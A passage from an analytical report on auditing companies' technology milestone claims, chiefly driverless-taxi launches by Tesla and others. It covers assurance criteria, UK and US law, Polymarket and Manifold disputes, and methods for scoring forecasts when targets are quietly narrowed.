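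A limit on a test score can produce the same pattern. According to Gallagher, a later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49% on MASK, just inside the company's 50% limit. One such score could be chance, but a dozen scores between 47% and 50% and none between 50% and 53% would be hard to explain innocently. Few companies have announced enough milestones for this kind of analysis, so an auditor would usually have to pool results from several companies and could not tell which of them were responsible.

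### What makes a promise auditable

Accountants who check claims outside ordinary financial statements follow the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner measures something against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Ciferi's *What are criteria (in assurance)?*, a guide for auditors, explains that a practitioner can't accept the job unless the criteria are suitable, meaning they have five characteristics. The invented firm's promise of "a driverless taxi service" in a city by June does poorly on most of them.

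| Characteristic | What it requires | The firm's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Helps users make decisions | Passes: riders and investors care about it |
| Completeness | Leaves out no relevant factor | Fails: no area, hours or number of riders |
| Reliability | Lets different people reach reasonably consistent results | Fails: auditors could disagree about a tiny service area |
| Neutrality | Free from bias | Doubtful: the firm chose words it could satisfy cheaply |
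| Understandability | Not open to very different interpretations | Fails: "in a city" could mean one street or all of them |

A practitioner would have to refuse the job or agree on better criteria, such as whether someone can book a ride between 95% of addresses. Ciferi notes that established criteria are presumed suitable, while those a company develops for itself are not. OpenAI's definition of a research intern would need to be clearer about reliability, because it gave no success rate.

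The value of an independent audit also depends on the standard it applies. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its thinner framework, because the company wrote it to be easy to satisfy. She points to financial accounting, where a separate board overseen by a federal regulator writes the standards. She also quotes an opposing view from Dean Ball, who thinks AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. An auditor of a milestone claim can avoid part of this dispute by judging the company against its own promise and listing what the promise left out, but a company that promised very little will still pass.

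### Britain puts the operating area into law

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* comes close to making deployment scope a matter of law. Under the Act, whether a vehicle can drive itself depends on the particular locations and circumstances, so the same car can qualify in one district but not in another. A vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is controlling it or monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately. The invented firm's monitored trips would not count as autonomous, whether the monitor was in the car or elsewhere.

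When the government authorizes a vehicle, it must specify the places and circumstances in which the vehicle passes the test, and enter the authorization in a public register. An auditor could then compare a company's claims with the limits the government set. The Texas register, by contrast, is based on the company's own statements and doesn't record an area.

This system is not yet running. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that rules on permits for passenger services took effect in May 2026, but the safety principles the government needs before it can authorize anything were still out for consultation until 9 September. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, says the government intends to implement the Act in 2027.

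The marketing rules will take effect sooner. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) lists eight terms, including "driverless", "self-driving" and "drive itself", that businesses may not use to promote vehicles that lack official approval as self-driving. This ban starts on 7 January 2027. A broader offense covers any communication likely to confuse road users about whether an unapproved vehicle can drive itself. "Robotaxi" is not one of the eight terms, but a company that used it for a supervised car could still commit the broader offense. The penalties include unlimited fines and up to two years in prison, and directors can be personally liable if they consented to the offense or caused it by neglect.

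These offenses would cover a supervised car sold as driverless, but not most other kinds of narrowing. Part 4 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies to messages aimed at people who use vehicles, so it might not cover a promise made only to investors. The confusion offense also applies only to unauthorized vehicles. If the government had approved a car for one district and the company implied that it worked across the whole city, general consumer law would apply instead. Morgan Lewis notes that Britain's competition regulator can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without first going to court.

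### Tesla in California

In December 2025, the California DMV ruled that Tesla had broken state law by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for features that only assist a driver (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). A judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend sales.

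On 17 February, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state and would keep its licenses. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving. Gizmodo's *Tesla Goes After California DMV, Suing Over False Advertising Decision* reports that the company sued on 13 February to reverse the ruling, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labeled it a false advertiser.

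The state got the labels changed, but only almost five years after the May 2021 advertising. The ruling also did nothing for people who had bought the software expecting more. Some of them are suing over a statement on Tesla's website, from October 2016 onward, that its cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026, a federal appeals court held that they could not sue as a group because they could not show that every member had seen the statement (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026).

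The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case continues. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider. The decision gives auditors a good reason to record where a promise appeared and how prominent it was. A saved web page proves what a company published, but buyers seeking their money back may also have to prove they read it.

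### Why US law is kinder to promises than to claims of success

Under the US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors in a public company generally can't win damages over a forward-looking statement, such as a forecast, if the company labeled it as one and added meaningful warnings. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress wanted companies to share their plans without facing a lawsuit every time a plan failed.

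The protection does not apply to statements about the present, to initial public offerings, or to cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the invented firm were a public company, the protection would probably cover "we will open a driverless taxi service by June", but it would not cover "our driverless taxi service has launched on schedule", which describes something that has supposedly happened. A company therefore takes a greater legal risk by falsely claiming success than by promising too much and openly missing the target.

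The SEC has acted on a case much like the invented firm's. In January 2025, it found that Presto Automation had misled investors by claiming that the AI system it sold to drive-through restaurants eliminated human order-taking. People had helped with the vast majority of orders. The SEC ordered Presto to stop such violations but did not fine it.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that deceive consumers. In February 2025 it finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company had to pay $193,000.

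| Rule or case | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISAE 3000 (Revised) | A professional standard, which matters only if someone commissions an engagement |
| UK authorization and register | Enacted in 2024, with implementation planned for 2027 |
| UK marketing offenses | Due to take effect on 7 January 2027 |
| California's ruling on Tesla's names | Tesla changed the names and sued to reverse the ruling |
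| Tesla buyers' lawsuit | Pending, without class certification |
| US protection for forward-looking statements | In force since 1995 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

### False alarms and borrowed data

An auditor who tracks many documents will mostly find edits that don't matter. Suppose a tracker records 500 edits in a year, of which 10 weaken a promise. If it flags 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 490, it will produce 58 alerts, of which only about one in six is real. At four hours per alert, in the middle of the range for Goldacre and colleagues, checking them all will take the auditor almost six working weeks. Publishing the alerts unchecked would be quicker, but it would wrongly accuse companies over 49 edits that did not matter.

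The best protection against factual mistakes is to send the company a draft with the evidence attached and a short deadline for replying, because a company will usually notice a mistake about itself faster than anyone else. It may also use the time to edit its pages, so the auditor should save them again before sending the draft.

Dependence on the company's own figures is harder to fix. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole" in the English system, where much of the data came from the trusts that the government was rating and nobody systematically checked it. They suggest, somewhat cynically, that officials who wanted good news had little reason to look. An auditor paid by the company can get much better access to its records, but may be lenient in order to be hired again.

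The English experience also suggests two partial remedies: spot checks and independent patient surveys. Inspectors made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three, so most wrong figures were probably honest mistakes. In 2004–05, hospitals reported dealing with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients remembered it that way. People misjudge how long they have waited, but a gap of 19 points would justify checking how the hospitals recorded waiting times. For a taxi service, the auditor could survey riders or watch cars in the street. Neither would reveal how often remote staff help, so the audit report should list what the auditor could not observe.

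### The audit report

The form below covers the invented firm's June launch and grades each piece of evidence by its source. A means the auditor saw it directly or has a saved copy. B means the firm reported it to a regulator under threat of penalties. C means it is the firm's unverified public statement, and D means it is the auditor's estimate. No evidence here is graded B, because the firm has filed nothing with a regulator.

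| Line | Entry | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Press release, 28 June: the driverless taxi service has launched on schedule | A |
| Original promise | January: "a driverless taxi service" in the city by the end of June | A |
| Left blank in January | Area, hours, riders, number of cars, conditions | A |
| Domain delivered | 12 of 150 square miles, 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., dry weather | C |
| Share of the city's trips | About 3%, from a travel survey | D |
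| User base delivered | 200 invited riders out of 900,000 residents | C |
| Public access | The auditor tried to sign up on 29 June and could not | A |
| Autonomy delivered | A monitor aboard on all 60 trips watched from 28 to 30 June | A |
| Scope ratios, as an ordinary listener understood the promise | Domain 0.03, user base 0.0002, autonomy 0 | D |
| Changes since January | Weekly copies show no notice of a reduction; a help page listing the limits appeared on 28 June | A |
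| Firm's reply to the draft | The monitors are temporary; no date for removing them | C |
| Could not be seen | How often monitors stepped in; whether remote staff also helped; how the firm chose its riders | None |
| Verdict | On time but quietly narrowed; confidence high, because the monitors alone rule out "driverless" | Rests on A |
| What would change the verdict | A prominent notice, on or before launch day, that monitors would be aboard | Not applicable |
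| Next review | 28 June next year, to see whether the service has expanded | Not applicable |

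## Writing and scoring forecasts when the target can be redefined

Someone who runs a forecast question usually has to answer yes or no, whereas an auditor can give a verdict like "on time but quietly narrowed" and explain it with evidence. The resolution criteria also have to be written before anyone knows what the company will launch. Tesla's launch of about ten cars in Austin in June 2025 was a hard test of such criteria, and several forecast questions about it got different answers.

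### One launch, four questions

Polymarket is a site where people trade shares that pay a dollar if they turn out to be right. Traders there could bet on the question "Will Tesla launch a driverless Robotaxi service before July?", and in mid-June they put the chance at 14%. Musk called the bet a "money-making opportunity", according to Electrek's *Elon Musk said to bet on Tesla delivering Robotaxi in June*. Tesla launched on 22 June, but the price of a "yes" share fell to about 2 cents by 30 June, with $7.2 million in bets, as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Tesla's robotaxi service launched last week*. One account had bought 420,000 "yes" shares at around 12 cents each, for roughly $50,000, and would have lost 86% of that by selling.

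The price fell because Polymarket's rules required a public launch and excluded any program restricted to "invite-only testers", and Tesla was admitting only people it had invited. Gizmodo's *Tesla Stans Can't Believe They're About to Lose a Boatload of Money* reports that some holders of "yes" shares argued that riders who paid $4.20 were customers rather than testers. Another holder, with 825,000 shares, argued that a rule against invite-only testers does not exclude all invite-only users. Landymore makes fun of this argument in *Tesla Bros Are Begging Polymarket to Change the Rules*, but it is a fair reading of that one phrase. The argument fails because the rules also required a service for the general public, and nobody could join Tesla's without an invitation. Polymarket could have avoided the dispute by leaving out the word "testers".

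The monitors might have caused a worse dispute. Electrek and Landymore thought that an employee in the passenger seat could disqualify the service. But the rules allowed a person aboard for emergencies unless that person was "physically positioned to take control", such as a safety driver in the driver's seat. If Tesla had opened its app to everyone on 29 June, the $7.2 million could have depended on whether a monitor in the passenger seat with a stop button was in such a position. Polymarket relied on "a consensus of credible reporting" to settle the matter. Electrek's Lambert, one of the reporters covering it, disclosed that he had bet on a related question about Tesla in California.

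Hetzner wrote that nobody can redefine the target of a prediction market once its terms are published. That was roughly true here. Traders challenged the "no" outcome twice, but "no" cost 99.9 cents in the last trades listed by Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket.

On Manifold, a play-money market, the person who writes a question normally decides the answer. *Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?* required Level 4 and no safety driver, and its author resolved it "no" on 3 July. One trader objected that Tesla's investor update had promised only a "pilot launch", which a service limited to invited riders would arguably satisfy.

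Others in the Manifold discussion replied that Tesla was letting people sign up for updates, not for rides.

Manifold's *Which of these Elon's promises will be true?* (2025) set a much lower bar, requiring only one paying customer, no driver in the car, and Tesla's own software doing the driving. Its creator resolved the Austin launch as "85% yes", taking off 15 points for the monitor. Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, took the longest to decide. His Manifold question, *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025), was still open in spring 2026.

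| Question | Invited riders | Employee aboard | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Did not count if "testers" | Allowed if not positioned to take control | "No" at 99.9 cents in the last trades |
| Manifold, "as planned" | Public access required | No safety driver | No |
| Manifold, "Elon's promises" | One paying customer was enough | No driver | 85% yes |
| Manifold, Reeves | Ten riders whom Tesla had not handpicked | No rule until after the launch | Open, with "yes" at 11% in spring 2026 |

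### The question that kept growing

In April 2025, Reeves predicted in AGI Friday's *We Regret To Inform You There Will Be No Tesla Robotaxis* that Tesla would not launch a Level 4 service in Austin by the end of August. A reader replied that Tesla was talking about 10 to 20 cars, "a tiny start, and they can still claim 'victory'". That was probably the best forecast anyone made about the launch, but no yes-or-no question could capture it.

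Reeves tried to cover every case in his rules for resolving the forecast. It would resolve "no" if the taxi service used a backup driver in the driver's seat, fixed routes, or remote driving. A service limited to a single neighborhood could still count if the area was big enough for a taxi to be useful. He had not expected an employee in the passenger seat, and he added rules for months afterward.

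| When | What Reeves added or clarified |
|---|---|
| By August 2025 | A monitor who must watch the road with a finger on a kill switch rules out Level 4 |
| November 2025 | Tentatively, miles with an empty driver's seat should grow roughly exponentially over the first year |
| December 2025 | A monitor's presence doesn't settle the matter; what counts is whether safety depends on the monitor |
| January 2026 | An emergency brake button counts as supervision, but a button that asks the car to stop when safe does not |
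| February 2026 | The cars must be at least as safe as human drivers |

The distinction between the two buttons is good because it identifies who is responsible for avoiding a crash. The growth rule is weaker because a cautious company with a Level 4 car might expand slowly, and a reckless company without one might expand fast. Reeves said he had assumed human-level safety all along, but J3016 does not define Level 4 by a crash rate, so anyone holding "yes" shares could fairly call the safety requirement a new condition.

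He also changed the title from Manifold's *Will Tesla launch level 4 robotaxis this summer?* (2025) to one beginning "Will we conclude", which explicitly made it a question about a later judgment.

That judgment relied on hindsight. Tesla still had to launch by 31 August 2025, but Reeves gave himself until the following summer to decide whether the cars it launched had been at Level 4. He reasoned that if Tesla could expand only after a software breakthrough, the August cars had not been at that level. In spring 2026 Tesla released a version that Musk had earlier described as the last piece needed for unsupervised driving, and a trader named Christopher Randles took the release as evidence for "no".

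Every question needs two dates, one for the event and a later one for the evidence. Using later evidence about an earlier event is sensible, but the rules have to allow it. Polymarket had a question on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins in the last days of May and disclosed the sale on 1 June. The final vote still went to "no", with 98.6% of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*.

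Reeves also set a default answer of "no", which would apply if monitors were still aboard after a year or if Tesla had not been open about remote operation and interventions by 22 June 2026. In the first week of that month, Tesla said that cars without monitors were available throughout its Austin zone, according to the Miami Herald. But a few months earlier, it had refused to tell Senator Markey how often remote workers help its cars. Unless Tesla disclosed this before the deadline, the answer under Reeves's rules would be "no".

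It is fair to put the burden of proof on the company that holds the data. It is harder to defend using a judge who had a position in the market, although Reeves disclosed this.

### Criteria for each part of the scope

Polymarket and Reeves wrote rules about the driver's seat, but Tesla put its employee in the front passenger seat. Rules that describe what a person can do are safer than rules about where the person sits. The criteria for the invented firm's taxi service might look like this.

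| Part | Criterion for "yes" | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Rides available between at least 95% of the city's addresses, at any hour | Whether one district is "the city" |
| User base | Any adult resident can book within a week of signing up | Whether invited riders are customers or testers |
| Autonomy | Nobody aboard, in a following car or at a distance watches the driving in order to intervene; advice is allowed when the car asks for it | Passenger-seat monitors and following cars |
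| Quantity | At least 1,000 paid rides a week for four weeks, starting by 30 June | One-day demonstrations |
| Evidence | Anything published by 30 September counts; if the answer is still unclear, it is "no" | Late disclosures and endless extensions |

Quantities need to be defined as carefully as the monitors. Under the question about Musk's promises, Randles asked how anyone would count "autonomous robotaxis" if owners could lend their cars to Tesla's fleet. He imagined 50,000 cars owned by Tesla and 2.8 million customers' cars that could in theory join. Of the customers' cars, 600,000 were in the one state that allowed it, 200,000 had tried it at some point, and 70,000 took part in the busiest week. Including Tesla's own cars, the total could be 2.85 million, 650,000, 250,000 or 120,000, and only the first would meet Musk's promise of a million.

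Some forecasting questions handle redefinable targets well. Metaculus, a forecasting site, lists one on whether Tesla will operate 400,000 driverless robotaxis "over any three consecutive months before 2032", so a brief publicity stunt could not satisfy it. Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Tesla operate a commercial ride-hailing* (2025) asked for a number instead of a yes or no, so a partial rollout would at least show up as a low number. However, the answer came from Tesla's own reports.

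It also helps to include an answer option for unexpected outcomes. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025), on the progress of Waymo and Tesla, has "Other" as a third option, which its eight forecasters gave a probability of 8%. Forecasting closes at the end of 2026 and the result is due two months later, which leaves time to gather evidence.

Even a careful author's wording can be misread. In the question about Musk's promises, the author wrote that he would answer "no" if the service was "not using fsd more than 90% of the time". According to an automated summary on the page, this meant that remote operators could do up to 90% of the driving. He apparently meant that the software had to do at least 90%, since he later justified his answer by saying that it did. A trader who read only the summary would have bet on a far easier target.

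### Will the company claim it, and will it be true?

A company can fail strict criteria and still announce a success, so it helps to forecast both. For the invented firm, one question is whether it will announce by 30 June that its driverless taxi service has launched. The other is whether it will by then have delivered what an ordinary listener in January understood it to be promising.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that the firm delivers the full service, a 45% chance that it narrows the service and claims success anyway, and a 30% chance that it does neither. If the firm would certainly announce a real success, the forecasts are 70% for "claimed" (25% + 45%) and 25% for "met". If the firm then claims success, the chance that it has delivered the full service is 25%/70%, or about 36%.

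Now suppose the forecaster answers only one vague question, "Will the firm launch a driverless taxi service by 30 June?", with a probability of 0.70. The firm opens its service with ten supervised cars. If the judge counts this as a driverless launch, the Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, which is good. If the judge doesn't, the score is 0.7² = 0.49, much worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 0.5. The forecaster predicted the firm's behavior equally well in both cases.

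If a single question leaves the judge to decide whether a narrowed launch counts, a clever forecaster will start to predict the judge's decision. With a 0.25 probability of a full launch, a 0.45 probability of a narrowed one, and an even chance that the judge accepts the narrowed one, the best forecast is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.475. That is neither the probability that the company meets the milestone (0.25) nor the probability that it claims to (0.70). With separate questions for "claimed" and "met", forecasters don't have to guess how the judge will read "driverless", and a narrowed launch gives scores of 0.09 and 0.0625 respectively.

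Polymarket's 14% was the price of a bet that Tesla would launch a service meeting the market's written rules. A bet that Tesla would announce a launch would presumably have traded much higher. Musk's followers, one of whom had lost $50,000 according to Electrek, could have bet on the announcement instead.

The "claimed" question is useful mainly next to the "met" question, since the gap between the two forecasts is the expected amount of narrowing.

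### When the answer is "85% yes"

Some sites let a judge resolve a question to a probability instead of to 0 or 1. If a Manifold question resolves to 85%, each "yes" share pays 85% of its full value. Someone who bought at 60% gains 25 points per share, and someone who bought at 90% loses 5.

Judges use this for two purposes. Reeves was willing to do it if he could not find out the truth about Tesla's cars, so *r* would have measured his uncertainty about a fact. In the case of the 85%, everyone knew there was a monitor in the car, and the number measured how much of the promise Tesla had kept. The author had never said how much a monitor should lower the number, so another judge could have chosen 40% just as reasonably.

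There are also two ways to score a forecast *p* against *r*. A scorer can treat *r* as the outcome and calculate (*p* − *r*)². Or the scorer can calculate the expected Brier score, as if the answer were "yes" with probability *r* and "no" otherwise:

*r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pr* + *r* = (*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

The two scores differ by *r*(1 − *r*), which is 0.1275 when *r* is 0.85 and does not depend on the forecast. Both scores are therefore lowest when *p* equals *r*, and both rank forecasters in the same order.

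| Forecast | (*p* − *r*)² | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.1275 |
| 0.70 | 0.0225 | 0.1500 |
| 0.40 | 0.2025 | 0.3300 |

The choice does matter when forecasters answer different questions. Under the squared difference, a perfect forecast on a murky question scores 0, so someone who picks many murky questions can look more skilled than someone who picks clear ones. The expected score suits uncertainty about a fact, because it is the score the forecaster would get on average if the truth became known. The squared difference suits partial credit, where there is no hidden fact to discover. A tournament should announce which score it will use, and for partial credit it should also publish the value of each part so that forecasters don't have to predict how the judge will weigh them.

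### A ladder of questions

A scorer can avoid choosing *r* by asking several yes-or-no questions, each stricter than the last. Each question below includes all the conditions above it.

| By 30 June | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the firm can book a ride | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Any adult resident can book one | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| The car has no employee aboard | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
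| Rides are available between 95% of addresses | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.1175 |

The probabilities must never rise from one step to the next, because meeting a harder condition also means meeting the easier ones before it. Each drop is the probability that the firm meets one condition but not the next. A drop from 0.9 to 0.6 means a 30% chance that the firm opens a service for invited riders and gets no further, which is what happened.

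Forecasters who expected a narrow launch score better on the ladder. An optimist who answered 0.9 to every question would score 0.61, and a pessimist who answered 0.1 to every question would score 0.21. If the last question had been the only one, the pessimist would have tied with the forecaster in the table.

Easy steps can distort the average score. If the organizer adds three nearly certain steps, such as the firm still existing in June, and the forecaster correctly gives each 0.99, the average falls from 0.1175 to about 0.07 with no gain in skill. The steps are also closely related, so four good scores on one launch are much weaker evidence of skill than good scores on four separate launches.

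A more basic problem is that firms don't always expand the parts of a deployment's scope in the same order. If the firm removed its monitors but kept its invitation list, it would fail the second step and get no credit for the third. In San Francisco in 2022, Cruise operated without safety drivers in a small domain, while Waymo used safety drivers in a large one. When the order is unclear, it is better to write a short ladder for each part of the scope and one final question that combines them.

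### How late was the full version?

A ladder can also use one definition with several deadlines. Manifold's *When will Tesla launch unsupervised full self driving?* works this way. Polymarket reused its wording in a similar way, first with a deadline of 31 July 2025 and later with one of 30 June 2026. The first version had 3,832 traders, the July version on Struct had 1,566 and the 2026 version on Struct had 174, so forecasters were losing interest as the cars improved.

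Suppose someone gives the full service a 10% chance of arriving by June 2025, 30% by December 2025, 50% by June 2026 and 70% by December 2026. It arrives in September 2026, so the outcomes for the four dates are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the average Brier score is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09)/4 = 0.11. A company cannot improve its result on such a question with a token launch, because only the full service counts as an arrival.

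The length of the delay still depends on the definition. Tesla's empty cars in Austin were seven months late if the first paid ride counts, nearly a year late according to the company's statement about the whole zone, and more than a year late according to the volunteers' log in The Next Web.

Some promises are never met, and leaving them out makes the average delay look too short. For example, suppose six of ten promises were met an average of one year late, and the other four are still unmet five years after their deadlines. The average delay across all ten is then at least (6 × 1 + 4 × 5)/10 = 2.6 years, and it will keep rising until the last four are met.

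| Method | What the scorer must fix in advance | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | The value of each part | Gives a single number | The values are a matter of taste |
| Ladder | The steps and their order | Records how far the launch got | Parts of the scope may not arrive in order |
| Delay | What counts as the full service | A token launch earns nothing | The answer may take years |

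For most milestones, it is best to combine a ladder at the original deadline with a question about when the full service will arrive. Partial credit is most useful as a fallback when a question is already open and its author failed to foresee something.

### When skeptics raise the bar

Skeptics, like companies, can redefine a target. A skeptic who predicted failure may look at a working system and find a reason it doesn't count.

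Brooks gives each of his predictions a date. "NET 2032" means that something will happen no earlier than 2032, "BY 2031" means that it will happen by then, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he sets at 2050. When a date passes, he marks the prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

Brooks later added a category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements with undisclosed human help. It matters most for his 2018 prediction that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pickup and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. But he did not concede that the prediction had failed, because humans were in the loop and the cars were less flexible than human drivers about where they stopped.

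In the Hacker News thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a commenter called bhelkey accused Brooks of "heavy handed rules lawyering". Bhelkey pointed out that Waymo had reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024, and thought that was good enough to be called self-driving. Another commenter replied that a disengagement means a return to manual control, so the figure leaves out remote advice. Bhelkey accepted this and said a car needing help every 10 to 20 minutes would not be at Level 4 either.

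Brooks's objection about stopping places is the stronger of his two because it comes from his own 2018 wording, which said "arbitrary". He took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and complains that the cars choose where to pick him up and rarely stop right at his house. His objection about remote humans is weaker because he says that "self-driving" implicitly meant Level 4, which permits remote assistance. If he accepted such help here, as he later did for his 50-city prediction, his forecast would be off by about eight years unless the objection about stopping places held.

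Bhelkey gave another example, Brooks's prediction that robots would not be able to find their way around the clutter in an American home. Brooks then excluded small four-legged robots, partly because they were unsafe near children and could do nothing useful. His defenders said that such robots scramble over clutter rather than around it, and that he had obviously meant useful household robots. They may be right about what he meant, but he had not included safety or usefulness in the original prediction.

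People on both sides of these arguments misremember the predictions. One defender, who had followed them since the first year, insisted that the self-driving prediction had always been about Level 5. Bhelkey quoted Brooks saying Level 4, and the defender thanked him for the correction.

In AGI Friday's *Is Tesla Still Faking It?*, Reeves admits that he seems "to be unfairly moving goalposts". He had predicted that no car would reach Level 4 without lidar, a laser sensor that Tesla does not use. He now allows himself the "retroactive wiggle room" to say he meant within another year or so of AI progress. To limit that wiggle room, he said in January 2026 that he would be "super wrong" if Tesla reached Level 4 by that summer. He also discloses that he went to graduate school with one of Waymo's chief executives and trusts the company more.

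Skeptics' forecasts deserve the same scrutiny as companies' promises. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". Tesla's growth later that year makes this look wrong, but he had not defined "real service", so he could still dispute that.

When a forecaster says a prediction meant something other than what was written, a scorer can publish two results, one for each reading. Suppose a skeptic has made 20 predictions, of which 12 were right, 4 were wrong and 4 are disputed. The skeptic's accuracy is 75% if the scorer leaves out the disputed four, 60% if they count as wrong and 80% if they count as right. The scorer should report the whole range. It also helps if someone who expected the opposite result judges the disputed predictions, because most people easily spot a new condition when it works against them.

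### What narrowed milestones do to base rates

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the share of similar past promises that came true. Brooks's chart seems to offer one for self-driving cars, with none of 18 promises kept. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with a true rate of up to about 17%. This bound assumes that the promises were independent, but most came from the same wave of excitement around 2017.

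That rate would also be wrong for Waymo in 2026. Brooks credits the company with a record of keeping its promises, and in January he thought it had a good chance of reaching ten cities that year. It had passed ten by September. Executives' guesses about a technology that hasn't been built belong in a different group from an operator's plans for its next few cities.

Questions that other people have already resolved are a poor substitute, because the answers don't show the scope of the deployment. The Austin launch appears in one Manifold archive as "no", the same as if Tesla had launched nothing, and in another as 85% of a success. An average of such answers mostly measures how strict the question writers were.

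Suppose companies have set 20 milestones. They met 5 as promised, narrowed the scope of 9 and claimed success, and missed 6. The base rate is 70% for claimed success and 25% for milestones met as promised. A forecaster who takes the 70% from press releases and applies it to a question that counts only milestones met as promised will be badly overconfident.

Suppose that 6 of the 9 narrowed projects reached their full scope within three years, but only 1 of the 6 missed ones did. A narrow launch would then be a strong sign that the full version was coming, since 67% of narrowed projects got there, compared with 17% of missed ones. A skeptic who records both groups as "no" loses this information. It is better to record the date of the claim, the scope on that date and the date of the full service, so that each forecaster can calculate the rate that fits the question.

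Timelines go wrong in a similar way. If a forecaster counts a supervised launch as the arrival of driverless taxis, the technology seems to arrive early and then stop improving. In early 2026, traders on Reeves's question worried that Tesla's program had stalled, because the Austin fleet had stayed small for months after its "launch". If they had dated the start from the first paid ride without a supervisor in the car, in January 2026, the slow months would have looked much less like a plateau.

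A long run of correct "no" answers can also make a skeptic look like a better forecaster than they are. In tdevassal's *Will a Tesla car demonstrate fully autonomous capability* (2021), a Metaculus question about that year, forecasters gave "yes" a 1% chance and the answer was "no", for a Brier score of 0.0001. Suppose someone asks the same kind of question every year and the answer is "no" until the tenth year, when it becomes "yes". A forecaster who says 1% every time is well ahead of one who says 10% after nine years, but has the worse average after ten, 0.098 against 0.090.
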